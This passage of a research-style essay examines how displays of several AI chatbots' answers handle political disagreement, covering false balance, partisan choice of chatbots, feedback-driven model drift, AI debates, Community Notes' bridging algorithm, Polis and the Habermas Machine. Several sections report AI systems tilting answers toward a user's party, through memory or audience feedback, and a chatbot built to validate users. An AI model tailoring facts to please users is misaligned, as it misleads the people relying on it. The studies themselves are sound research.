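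News organisations have had to write rules against false balance. In 2011, the BBC's governing body criticised the broadcaster for "undue attention to marginal opinion" on climate change, as *A dangerous balancing act* recounts. The governing body later told the BBC to establish what scientists agree on and make that clear. The American broadcaster NPR has a similar rule. AI developers also write such rules. The guidelines for the open model Apertus, in *Apertus* (2025), treat it as a failure if the model suggests that verifiable climate science is ambiguous or unproven.

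The table applies five possible rules to the split over warming and to the economists' split over the minimum wage.

| Rule | Warming, one model in ten dissents | Minimum wage and jobs, economists divided |
|---|---|---|
| Equal space for each position | A fringe claim gets half the display | Matches expert opinion |
| Space in proportion to the models | The claim gets a tenth, or more if someone adds models that share it | Depends on the models, which may all agree |
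| Show a view only if two models hold it | Hides the claim | Hides the dispute if the models agree |
| Show the view and say where the evidence lies | The claim appears with a statement that nearly all climate scientists reject it | Both views appear with the economists' percentages |
| Never present settled science as disputed | The model corrects the claim | Does not apply |

The second and third rules are easy to automate, but their results depend on which models are in the panel. They would also treat a lone model the same whether or not a good study supports it. The last rule protects the science but gives no guidance on unsettled questions, and it leaves the developer to decide which questions are settled.

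The best general rule is to say where the evidence lies, and the experiments suggest how to apply it. The expert consensus should come first, with its source and date, so that users can check who declared the question settled and when. The minority view should get a sentence or two instead of a column, followed by a direct reply to its main claim, since replies protected the television audience better than extra speakers did. If a dissenting model cites evidence that the other models did not address, the display should show that evidence even if no other model agrees.

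The rule covers only questions that evidence can answer. A display can report that 93% of the economists in Koehler's study considered a carbon tax the cheaper way to cut emissions, but it should not use that figure to suggest that opposing the tax is a fringe position.

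## Choosing the AI that agrees

A careful summary of the evidence can't help a voter who has already switched to a chatbot whose answers they like better. *Motivated selection* means choosing, among conflicting answers or models, the one that suits one's prior views. A voter can do this by picking one chatbot without seeing the others' answers, or by reading several answers and adopting the one that fits. Researchers have tested the choice of chatbot directly, but the evidence on choosing among answers comes only from related experiments.

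### Party and the choice of chatbot

*Political identity drives choice of large language models—even when accuracy is incentivized*, a working paper by Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026), reports the main experiment. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*. 1,884 Americans judged answers from four AI systems and later chose a system for a task that paid them for accuracy. Some participants, picked at random, saw the systems' real names, while others saw neutral labels. The researchers also varied whether political or general-knowledge questions came first.

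Republicans chose Grok more often than Democrats did, and Democrats chose Claude more often. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 points in the later, paid one. If there were only two chatbots, one closer to each party, a gap of 19.9 points would mean that about 60% of each party's supporters chose the closer one and about 40% chose the other.

The larger gap in the paid task doesn't show that payment made people more partisan. Participants did that task later, after they had seen the systems' answers, and payment was not one of the two factors the researchers randomized.

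Overall, 71% of participants returned to a system they had preferred before, compared with the 25% expected from random choice among four. The values that Törnberg and colleagues derive for each group imply about 77% when participants saw the names and 65% when they didn't. The researchers warn that returning to a system may reflect its perceived quality as well as habit or politics.

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) found stronger sorting by ideology. It tested two fact-checking bots built on GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning news sites and was told to reflect a left-leaning ideology, and the other was its right-leaning counterpart. In one study, 293 Americans chose between the bots after seeing examples of their sources, such as The Guardian and MSNBC for the left-leaning bot and Fox News and Breitbart for the right-leaning one. Among liberals,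 88.8% chose the left-leaning bot, compared with 75.4% of moderates and 35.8% of conservatives.

People were much less partisan about believing a bot than about choosing one. In the other study, 412 people used both bots in random order and rated their trust in headlines on a five-point scale before and after. Trust rose by 0.93 points on average when a bot correctly confirmed a true headline and fell by 0.78 when it correctly rejected a false one. The perceived political distance between user and bot mattered only for true headlines that the user found unwelcome, where a distant bot raised trust somewhat less. People also followed the bots' mistakes, with trust in a true headline falling by 0.96 points when a bot called it false.

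Picking the congenial bot sacrificed little accuracy in this study, because both bots had to cite fact-checking sites where possible and both were usually right. The choice may matter more outside the laboratory. On the social network X, Grok and Perplexity gave opposite verdicts on 13.6% of the posts that both checked, according to *@Grok Is This True?*. In preliminary research cited by He and colleagues, Republican users tended to pick Grok. Disagreement can be much more common when models have to take sides. Сизов (2026) reports in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* that the consumer apps refused to name a candidate in the 2026 midterms, but when researchers used the developers' interface to make Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol choose in nearly 500 races, the two agreed less than 10% of the time.

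### When an agreeable AI deserves trust

A voter who prefers a chatbot that agrees with them may be reasoning well. Suppose the voter is 80% sure that identification laws lower turnout and knows nothing about a model except that it is either good (right 90% of the time) or poor (right 50% of the time), with equal probability. By the voter's lights, a good model will answer that the laws lower turnout with probability $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$, and a poor one with probability 0.5. After reading that answer, the voter should believe that the model is good with probability

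$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.74}{0.5 \times 0.74 + 0.5 \times 0.5} = 60\%.$$

The figure would be 34% after the opposite answer. The voter in this example has a prior belief but no motive to prefer either answer, and still ends up placing more trust in the model that agrees. This reasoning is only as sound as the 80% figure it relies on. It also becomes circular if the voter trusts the model because it agreed and then counts the same agreement as confirmation from a proven source.

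To detect a motive, researchers need a situation in which prior beliefs give no reason to trust one message over another. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (Qiao, 2026) describes how Thaler (2024) created one. Participants guessed the answer to a politicised factual question, then read a message saying the true answer was higher or lower than their guess. The message came from a source that was either always right or always wrong, and participants didn't know which. Someone who thinks the true answer is equally likely to be above or below their guess should trust both messages equally. Participants put too much trust in the messages that favoured their own party.

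The experiments on choosing a chatbot don't separate motive from belief this well. Three quarters of the moderates in the fact-checking study picked the left bot, so some people may have been judging the quality of its sources. It was slightly more accurate, correctly labelling 88–91% of true headlines, compared with 80–86% for the right bot. Party differences can also reflect differences in education. *The Politics of AI* reports that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work in early 2026, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for education.

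A clearer test would show people each chatbot's past accuracy on similar questions before they choose. It is reasonable to rely on the chatbot with the better record, even if it also agrees with the user. If people still picked the less accurate one when it shared their politics, their beliefs about accuracy would be a poor explanation for their choice.

The test works only for facts. A voter deciding whether a state should pass a voter identification law may sensibly consult an AI that shares their values, much as they might follow the advice of a party or a newspaper. But shared values give the voter no reason to think that the AI is more accurate about the law's effect on turnout.

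### How feedback could drive models apart

Partisan choices might also change the chatbots. Developers refine models with human feedback, such as which answers users prefer. If Democrats and Republicans use different models and each model learns from its own audience, the models could drift apart and attract even more divided audiences. Törnberg and colleagues call this the *centrifugal alignment spiral*. It can happen only if politics influences which model people choose, feedback from different audiences changes the models, and people notice and respond to these changes.

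To test the effect of feedback, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on 500 questions from American opinion surveys. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and simulated users picked the ones they liked best and least. For one copy, 90% of these users were Democrats and 10% were Republicans, and for the other the shares were reversed. Both copies then answered 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely. The table shows how often they chose different answers. The figures for stronger training are averages of five runs.

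| Model | Different answers, stronger training | Different answers, gentler training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% | 3.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% | Not tested |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% | 3.8% |

In all 15 runs of the stronger training, the copy with the mostly Democratic audience gave more Democratic answers on average. The Qwen copies still differed on 34–40% of questions about a whole subject, such as economic policy, that had been left out of their training. Some of the differences could be random. The researchers didn't train two copies separately on the same mix of feedback, so they couldn't measure how much copies differ by chance.

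This was a severe stress test. The feedback was synthetic, and each simulated user preferred whichever available answer was most popular in their party, so a party that split 55 to 45 on an issue produced the same feedback as a unanimous one. The audiences were also split 90 to 10 by party, far more divided than those in the experiment with real people. With equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, a gap of 19.9 points between two chatbots would produce audiences of about 60 to 40.

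The researchers used a simulation to study what happens when choice and feedback influence each other. It places 5,000 users and four models on a political scale from −1 to 1. If $z_t$ is a model's position in round $t$ and $\bar f_t$ is the average position expressed in its users' feedback, then

$$z_{t+1} = z_t + \eta(\bar f_t - z_t) - \lambda z_t.$$

Each round, the model moves towards its audience's average position, $\bar f$, at a rate $\eta$ and back towards neutral at a rate $\lambda$. If the audience stayed the same, the model would settle at $\eta\bar f/(\eta+\lambda)$. In the main simulation, $\eta$ is 0.05, $\lambda$ is 0.01, and the users form two groups centred on −0.4 and 0.4. If 90% of a model's audience came from the group centred on 0.4, the average position would be 0.32 and the model would settle at about 0.27. If 60% did, it would settle at about 0.07.

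In the simulation, users also respond as the models move, and small initial differences can grow. Whether they grow depends on how strongly users react to politics and how strongly models react to feedback. Some estimates based on the real experiments imply that the differences would grow and others imply that they wouldn't, so Törnberg and colleagues don't predict that models will split along party lines. They also haven't shown that people would notice the differences this kind of training creates and choose models accordingly. Companies disclose little about how they use feedback, so it is hard to tell whether the process has begun.

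If it has, a developer could interrupt it by mixing feedback from both parties. In a test with a very small model and one run per setting, two copies of the model differed on 31.9% of new questions when each learned from its own audience, on 16.9% when half of the feedback came from the general population, and on 3.8% when all of it did. The 3.8% is probably random variation, because both copies were learning from the same population in that setting. A company whose users mostly support one party would need feedback from outside its audience, and someone would have to decide whose preferences count as the shared standard.

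A single chatbot can also adapt to each user, which may make switching unnecessary. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports a test with 160 American ChatGPT users in the days before the midterms. Each asked the same questions twice with the chatbot's memory on and twice with it off. With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's party by a tenth of a standard deviation. Most users would not notice an effect this small, and they would have no second model's answers to compare.

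### Conflicting answers on one screen

A multi-model display shows users the unwelcome answer without their having to seek it out. Nobody seems to have directly tested which answer partisans adopt when several chatbots give conflicting answers to a political question. The closest evidence comes from people with known beliefs who judged debates between AIs.

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues screened 650 people and selected 34 with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged whether a claim was true, questioned one or two AIs about it, and then judged it again. Pairs of AIs argued opposite sides, while a single AI argued an assigned side, which was the right one about half the time.

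| Participants | Accuracy before and after a debate | Accuracy before and after a single AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptics | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Sceptics and people with mainstream beliefs both gained about 7 points from the debates. Debates outperformed a single AI by more for people with mainstream beliefs, but only because the single AI made them less accurate. Sceptics were therefore no worse than others at using two conflicting answers, which is encouraging for multi-model displays.

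Confidence mattered more. Among people whose first answer was wrong, those who had been least sure corrected it after 61.5% of debates, and those who had been most sure after 33.3%. Motivated selection would produce this pattern, but so would reasonable people keeping beliefs that they think rest on good evidence. Participants also often changed their answers when a single AI contradicted them, switching to its answer 75% of the time when it was right and 51% of the time when it was wrong.

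*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro and colleagues) used less heated subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers chose questions where a common misconception would lead people to a specific wrong answer. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but did not improve after a conversation with a single AI. Random guessing would have scored about 50%, so up to half of the gain may have come from people doubting their first answer and guessing again.

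Shorter exchanges may help less. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 about hard subjects such as contract law and surgery. Those who also saw one AI-written argument for each of two possible answers were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who didn't. The model alone scored 75%.

In these experiments, each side had an advocate, and participants had no brand to be loyal to. A real display would include brands and let users drop models that disagree with them. That option is a serious weakness if users drop the models that influence them most. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), participants trusted a chatbot with opposing views less than the other chatbots, yet it changed their opinions more.

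### Competing explanations of the same fact

Models may also agree on a fact but explain it differently. If turnout fell after a state passed a voter identification law, one model might attribute the drop to the law and another to a dull election. Qiao studied the choice between competing explanations with coloured balls, about which people have no prior political beliefs.

A computer picked one of two urns, X or Y, and one of two carts. The cart determined the mix of purple and orange balls in each urn. Participants saw one ball and estimated the probability that it came from urn X. In some rounds they received more money if the urn was X, whatever they answered, which gave them a reason to hope for X without making it more likely.

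Take an invented case in which both urns and both carts are equally likely and the ball is purple.

| | Purple balls in X | Purple balls in Y | Chance of drawing purple | Probability of X after a purple ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart A | 70% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Cart B | 30% | 80% | 55% | 27% |

The correct method is to weigh both carts, which gives X a probability of 48%. Someone who picks only the explanation that fits best will choose cart B and answer 27%. But the two fits are so close that a slight wish for X could make cart A look better and move the answer to 70%. Averaging the two explanations avoids this sudden jump.

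Qiao found that the extra payment raised estimates for X by 8.4 percentage points among people who picked one explanation and by 0.5 points among those who averaged. More than 60% of participants averaged and about 17% picked, though a third counted as pickers under a different statistical method. People with more extreme views about the economy were more likely to be pickers, which suggests the problem may be greatest among committed partisans.

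Asking users to pick the best answer, as a vote on compar:IA does, could therefore do harm. Asking how likely each explanation is might work better. Often the most accurate reading is that the law explains some of the fall and the dull election explains some, and a user who has to divide 100 points between the two can reach it easily.

### Hidden names, recorded answers and payment

Hiding the models' names reduced loyalty, but about 65% of participants still returned to a system they knew only by a neutral label. Readers can also infer a model's politics from its answers, as they did in the Polarization Research Lab's blind study of slant. Hiding names may still help, because supporters of both parties preferred less slanted answers in the comparisons Hall describes in *AI's Political Architecture*. By contrast, the people who chose a fact-checking bot from a list of news outlets mostly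 picked one from their own side.

*Artificial Intelligence Circumvents Identity-Driven Biases in Source Selection* reports that people in a paid political fact-checking task preferred AI sources to human sources from the opposing group. An AI known as the other party's chatbot might lose this advantage. A display that hides model names for this reason should still show each model's past accuracy on the subject.

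The benefit of recording an answer before seeing the advice is harder to assess. Most of these experiments had everyone do it, as a way to measure change, so they can't show what would have happened without it. It clearly isn't enough to protect users. In the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 106 people wrote down how likely each answer was, read GPT-4's answer and then researched the question online. Their confidence in the model's answer rose even when it was wrong. Writing down a view might also make partisans defend it, especially if other people can see it. A private record seems safer, and its main use may be to show users afterwards whether they changed their minds only when the AI agreed with their party.

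Paying people for accuracy did not remove the party gap in which chatbot they chose. The payments may have been too small to matter, but Törnberg and colleagues' summary doesn't give the amounts. Still, people who choose a chatbot because they sincerely think it is the most accurate will choose it however much they are paid for accuracy, and nobody would pay them outside an experiment. They need evidence about which chatbot is right more often.

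Warnings seem even less effective. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people used a chatbot instructed to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable. One version carried a banner with the warning "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

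A more promising approach is to have users choose a model before they read any answers, based on the unnamed models' records on similar questions. They could still disagree with the model they chose, but they couldn't pick it for its conclusion. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning which of two equally accurate models gives the answer that suits the user's party. If people who choose after reading adopt that answer more often than people who choose before, the difference would measure how much the usual display lets users select a model for its conclusion. To separate motive from prior belief, the test would need questions on which participants hope for a particular answer but have no view about which answer is correct.

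## Community Notes and the display of agreement between opponents

Voters who prefer different chatbots may still accept some of the same claims, and a display can show those claims. *Bridging* means ranking or highlighting content by its approval among people who usually disagree. A prominent example is Community Notes on the social network X, where volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts and other volunteers' ratings determine which ones the public sees.

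Twitter, now X, launched Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. An early version showed a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". That rule favoured whichever political camp submitted more ratings. Research reviewed in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026) found that raters tended to mark notes by political opponents as unhelpful.

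### The rating model

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the model that replaced the 84% rule. A rating of 1 means "helpful" and 0 means "not helpful". The model predicts the rating that rater $u$ will give note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

The overall mean, $\mu$, reflects how readily raters in general mark notes as helpful. The rater intercept, $i_u$, is higher for lenient raters. The product of the viewpoint factors, $f_u$ for the rater and $f_n$ for the note, is positive when the two lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The note intercept, $i_n$, is the approval left after the model accounts for leniency and viewpoint, and it serves as the note's score.

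Nobody tells the model which party a rater supports. It infers all of these numbers from past ratings by minimising

$$\sum e_{un}^2 + 0.15\,(\mu^2+i_n^2+i_u^2) + 0.03\,(f_n^2+f_u^2),$$

where $e_{un}$ is the difference between the actual and the predicted rating. The other terms penalise large values. In these 2022 settings, the penalty on intercepts (0.15) was five times the penalty on viewpoint factors (0.03). The model therefore explains as much approval as it can by shared viewpoint and credits the note itself only with what is left.

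In the 2022 version, a note appeared publicly if it scored at least 0.40, and it counted as "not helpful" if it scored −0.08 or below. Notes in between needed more ratings. X has revised its rules repeatedly since then, so the published threshold of 0.40 may not be the only requirement today. In June 2026, a note in practice also needed about ten ratings to appear, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026).

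In an invented example, $\mu$ is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient, and each has a viewpoint of −1 (left) or +1 (right). Ten people rate each note. The scores are calculated with the 2022 penalties applied to every rating.

| Note | Left raters who found it helpful | Right raters who found it helpful | Average rating | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 0.52 |
| B | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 80% | 0.25 |
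| C | 10 of 10 | None rated it | 100% | 0.13 |

Notes A and B have the same average rating, but only A's score passes 0.40. The model gives B a viewpoint factor of −0.51, which accounts for most of the difference between left and right raters and leaves little to raise B's score. Note C has a perfect average but the lowest score, because its approval could come entirely from a shared viewpoint and the model penalizes that explanation less than a high score.

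However, the model does not give each camp a veto. If all five left raters and three of the five right raters liked a note, its average would be 80% and its score 0.52, the same as A's. When both sides have the same number of raters, the score depends only on the average. A designer who wants to require a clear majority in both camps has to add a separate rule.

X's system also ran the calculation twice. After the first run, it removed raters whose early ratings matched the provisional result less than 66% of the time, as well as people who had written too many poor notes. These filters removed about half of the raters and ratings.

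### Belief, sharing and delay

Wojcik and colleagues tested the notes on random samples of Twitter users. In December 2021, people who saw a note chosen by this kind of model were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw the post alone. Notes chosen by the 84% rule reduced agreement by 22%. In a larger survey in April 2022, notes chosen by the model that Twitter had adopted reduced agreement by 26%, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans.

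Both parties also found the notes chosen by the model more helpful than those chosen by simpler methods, by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans. But nearly 80% of Democrats found the model's choices helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans.

In the surveys, notes made people less likely to agree with a post's claim but had no significant effect on whether they called the post accurate. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that some readers accept that a claim is wrong but feel that the post expresses a larger truth. A partisan could likewise accept a correction about turnout without changing their opinion of the voting law.

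Notes also reduce sharing. In a randomised test on Twitter, people who saw a note on a post were 25–34% less likely to like or repost it than people who did not see the note. Miller and colleagues cite two later studies by other researchers. One found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and the other found that misleading posts with notes spread 62% less on average.

Most notes are never shown to the public. Mohammadi and colleagues analysed 1.6 million notes from the programme's first four years, to January 2025. Only 8.3% reached "helpful" status, and 87.7% were still waiting for more ratings. Donald Trump's post of his police mugshot attracted 90 notes, more than any other post, and none appeared. Some notes should stay hidden, since many only argue that a post needs no correction. But Mohammadi and colleagues also cite a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate that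 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 presidential election never reached the public.

The notes that did appear took 26 hours on average. Another study in the review found a delay of 15 hours, by which time a post had typically reached 80% of its audience. Even if a note then halved the remaining spread, the post would lose only about a tenth of its total audience.

### AI writers and human raters

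X tried to shorten the delay by letting AI programs propose notes, starting in September 2025. A year later, 86% more notes were reaching the public each day. The company's own program, Community Writer, uses versions of its Grok model. In June 2026, it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those shown. When Community Writer and another writer both proposed a note on the same post, Community Writer was first 60% of the time. These figures come from Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at X's parent company.

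AI and human writers often propose notes on different posts. Among posts with a published note, 42% had no human proposal and 30% had no AI proposal. In a field test (Li and Bakker, 2026, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*), left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters gave AI-written notes more positive ratings than human-written ones.

Only human ratings can make a note public, and raters see a label on notes that an AI wrote. But Community Writer first uses models to predict which posts will end up with a helpful note and which drafts raters will like. It can also delete its own note after as few as three ratings if another model predicts that the note will fail. This saves volunteers' time, and the program's notes used only 22% of all ratings. It also means that raters judge drafts already selected to suit their taste.

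In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) points out that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the system. Human raters can reject their notes, but they can't approve a note that nobody proposed. X supplies half of the published notes, so it has some influence over which posts get corrected, even without voting on any note.

### Polis and the map of opinion groups

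Community Notes shows the public only the notes that succeed, whereas Polis, an online consultation tool, shows agreement and disagreement together. Participants write short statements about an issue and vote on each other's. The software groups people who voted alike and displays the groups, the statements they disagree on and those they agree on. *Habermolt* (2026), a paper on AI representatives in deliberation, calls the result "the geometry of disagreement".

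Polis finds shared statements by looking for agreement within every group. It essentially multiplies together the share of each group that agrees, so a low share in any group lowers the result. In a hypothetical consultation on voter identification, 800 participants fall into one group and 200 into another.

| Statement | Agree in the group of 800 | Agree in the group of 200 | Agree overall | Product |
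|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state should issue identification cards free of charge | 76% | 76% | 76% | 0.58 |
| The law is mainly an attempt to keep people from voting | 90% | 20% | 76% | 0.18 |

An ordinary poll would report the same support for both statements. Polis would highlight the first as common ground and show the second as a point of division, even though the smaller group has only a fifth of the participants.

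Sorting people into groups makes the map easy to read, but the boundaries can be artificial. Someone halfway between two groups still has to go into one of them. Community Notes avoids this by placing raters on a continuous scale, which is harder to explain to the public.

Polis also works only with the statements people submit. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that voting on separate statements can miss people's reasoning. Two groups might both reject a law, one because it goes too far and the other because it does not go far enough, and their votes on it would look the same.

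### The Habermas Machine and the group statement

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine writes the shared statement itself. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who argued that people can reach agreement when they reason together under fair conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 adults in the UK (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

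In a typical session, five people each wrote a private paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements. A second model predicted how each person would rank them, and a voting rule combined the predictions to choose the best ones. Participants ranked these themselves and wrote criticisms of the winning statement. The system used the criticisms to draft revised statements, and the group voted again. Each question took about 15 minutes.

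To compare the machine with people, the researchers asked one member of each of 75 groups to act as mediator and offered a bonus for statements that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat an experienced mediator.

Criticism improved the statements. In three further sets of groups, participants chose the revised version over the first draft 64–68% of the time. They may have preferred whichever version came last, so in another experiment the researchers gave everyone a second round of statements, only some of which the machine had written after reading the criticisms. Participants ranked the statements written with the criticisms higher.

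Opinions also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement in each group by subtracting the smaller side's share from the larger side's, so a four-to-one split scored 60 points. This measure rose by about 8 points after the sessions. In the first set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. People who only read and rated each other's opinions showed no such change, so the statements seem to have done more than inform participants of other views.

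The gains varied by subject. In an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to match the UK population, support for raising the minimum wage rose from 77% to 85%, but opinions on Brexit did not change.

The machine's output suits a group that has to act together, such as a committee drafting a proposal. It is less suitable for a voter who wants to know where people differ, because a polished paragraph may not show who gave way. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's related objection that aiming for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, and that Habermas did not treat consensus as its goal. Tessler and colleagues reply that a statement can record several views and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a "settled disagreement". For a political display, the instructions to the drafting model should require it to record differing views,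 since maximising approval alone does little to reward mentioning what divides people.

### Marking claims in AI answers

A multi-model display could combine these methods. Suppose a voter asks several models whether their state should require photo identification at the polls. The display breaks the answers into separate claims and removes the models' names. People from different camps then rate each claim. For a factual claim, they judge whether it is accurate and whether its source supports it. For a value claim, they say whether they agree. In this sketch, which uses invented figures, 200 people from each of two camps have rated every claim except the last.

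| Claim from the AI answers | Accepted in camp 1 | Accepted in camp 2 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some eligible voters have no photo identification | 88% | 79% | Accepted across camps |
| If the law requires a card, the state should issue it free | 91% | 76% | Accepted across camps |
| The law would lower turnout | 74% | 22% | Contested |
| Preventing fraud justifies some inconvenience to voters | 31% | 85% | Contested |
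| A new study found no change in turnout | – | – | Not yet rated |

The labels depend only on the human ratings. Even if all the models wrote that the law would lower turnout, the claim would still be labeled contested, and the models' agreement might only reflect shared errors. The display should therefore put "accepted by people in both camps" next to claims that qualify and leave out how many models made them, because readers could easily mistake agreement among models for agreement between the camps.

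A display should label a claim "accepted across camps" only when people's actual ratings support it. Developers will be tempted to replace the raters with a model that predicts their ratings, because people are slow. The label would then present the model's guess as people's own judgement. The Habermas Machine and Community Writer both make such predictions, but in both systems people vote afterwards. A display could use predictions to choose which claims to send to raters first.

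The percentages for each camp are more useful to readers than a score like 0.52, but they need enough raters. With 200 people per camp, a figure of 76% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points if the raters are a random sample. With five people per camp, four approvals would be weak evidence of what the camp thinks. Random samples would also represent each camp better than X's volunteers do, because the volunteers choose what to rate and a few of them supply a large share of the ratings.

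Collecting ratings takes time, so the method suits questions that many people ask, such as those about a ballot measure in the weeks before a vote. The operator could collect ratings in advance and reuse them until the facts change. For a question nobody has asked before, every claim would be unrated, and the display should distinguish unrated claims from contested ones.

To test whether the labels help, researchers could show participants the same mix of true and false claims, with labels for some participants and without them for others. The labels would be useful if they helped participants tell true claims from false ones, including claims their own party dislikes, rather than only making them believe everything marked "accepted".

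### Approval and truth

People who disagree about politics can share a mistake. Both sides might accept a popular myth about how the state counts postal votes, and the display would mark it as common ground. Mohammadi and colleagues contrast Community Notes, which relies on consensus among people with different perspectives, with traditional fact-checking, which relies on evidence.

In practice, approval from raters in opposing camps has been a fairly good sign that a note is accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 vaccines to be entirely accurate. Raters see a note's sources, and people with opposing views have different reasons to look for faults in it.

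But this reply works in only one direction. A true claim may fail to win approval because one camp dislikes it, as seems to have happened to many accurate notes about the 2024 election. Wojcik and colleagues acknowledged this risk from the start, warning that a bridging system could choose good notes mainly on trivial topics. A "contested" label is therefore weak evidence that a factual claim is doubtful. Used alone, the label would create false balance whenever one party rejects settled science.

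For factual claims, the display should put the evidence before the ratings. The entry on turnout might begin with what the best studies found, followed by "most people in camp 2 do not accept this". The ratings can come first for value claims, which evidence can't settle.

### Minorities outside the main camps

A model with one viewpoint factor captures one division among raters, usually the largest, and can miss people who differ from both main camps. Suppose 95% of raters belong to two large camps, and 80% of each camp accept a claim about the cost of getting an identification card. The other 5% live far from any office that issues the cards, and only 10% of them accept the claim. Overall approval is 76.5%, so a display that shows only the two camps would mark the claim as accepted, even though most of the people who know the most about the cost reject it.

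Polis could reveal this if its software treated the small group as separate. The product of the shares would then fall from 0.64 to 0.064. But any small group could block common ground in the same way, including one with a baseless view. It seems better to keep the label and add a line on who disagrees and why, which would let the group inform readers without giving it a veto.

The 2022 version of Community Notes filtered out raters who often disagreed with the provisional results. Such a filter removes careless and malicious raters, but it may also remove thoughtful dissenters. A display with a similar filter could publish how its labels would change if it counted everyone's ratings.

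The Habermas Machine gives some evidence that a system can avoid simply following the majority. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and in the researchers' text analysis their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first drafts and 36% in the revised statements. Participants' criticisms of the drafts seem to have caused the increase, so a display should let people explain their objection to a claim as well as rate it. But participants' own opinions still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority, and a fair statement doesn't guarantee the minority any influence over what happens next.

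### Organised rating

Political groups have a reason to manipulate the labels. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate as unhelpful a note that corrected one of the channel's posts. The note had become public after about three hours and lost its "helpful" status about a day later. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal caused the change, but the journalists found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another.

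Bridging makes it hard to promote a partisan note, because more votes from one camp add little to its score. Note C had unanimous approval but scored only 0.13. Suppressing a note is easier, since the other camp only has to withhold its approval. Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed simulations in which a small fraction of poor raters could keep helpful notes from appearing. A rater could also earn a reputation as a moderate by rating uncontroversial notes sensibly for months, then use it to influence the few notes that matter.

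X publishes the algorithm and the ratings, which lets outsiders look for suspicious patterns but also shows manipulators what they have to do. Designers of a display of AI answers could guard against manipulation better by inviting a random sample of people to rate each claim, so that a channel's subscribers couldn't all choose to rate the same one. They could also hide the results until enough people have rated. Random sampling costs money because people who did not volunteer usually expect payment, but a state election involves a limited number of common questions, and each needs only a few hundred raters.

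Writers can also exploit the rating system without any false ratings. An AI that learns what both camps approve of may produce claims that nobody could object to, such as "elections should be fair and secure". Tessler and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper that optimising for endorsement in very large groups might lead to short, bland statements. Voters would see plenty of agreement in a display filled with these but learn almost nothing about the law. The operator should therefore choose claims for their importance to the decision before anyone rates them, and keep the contested ones even if they make the page look divided.
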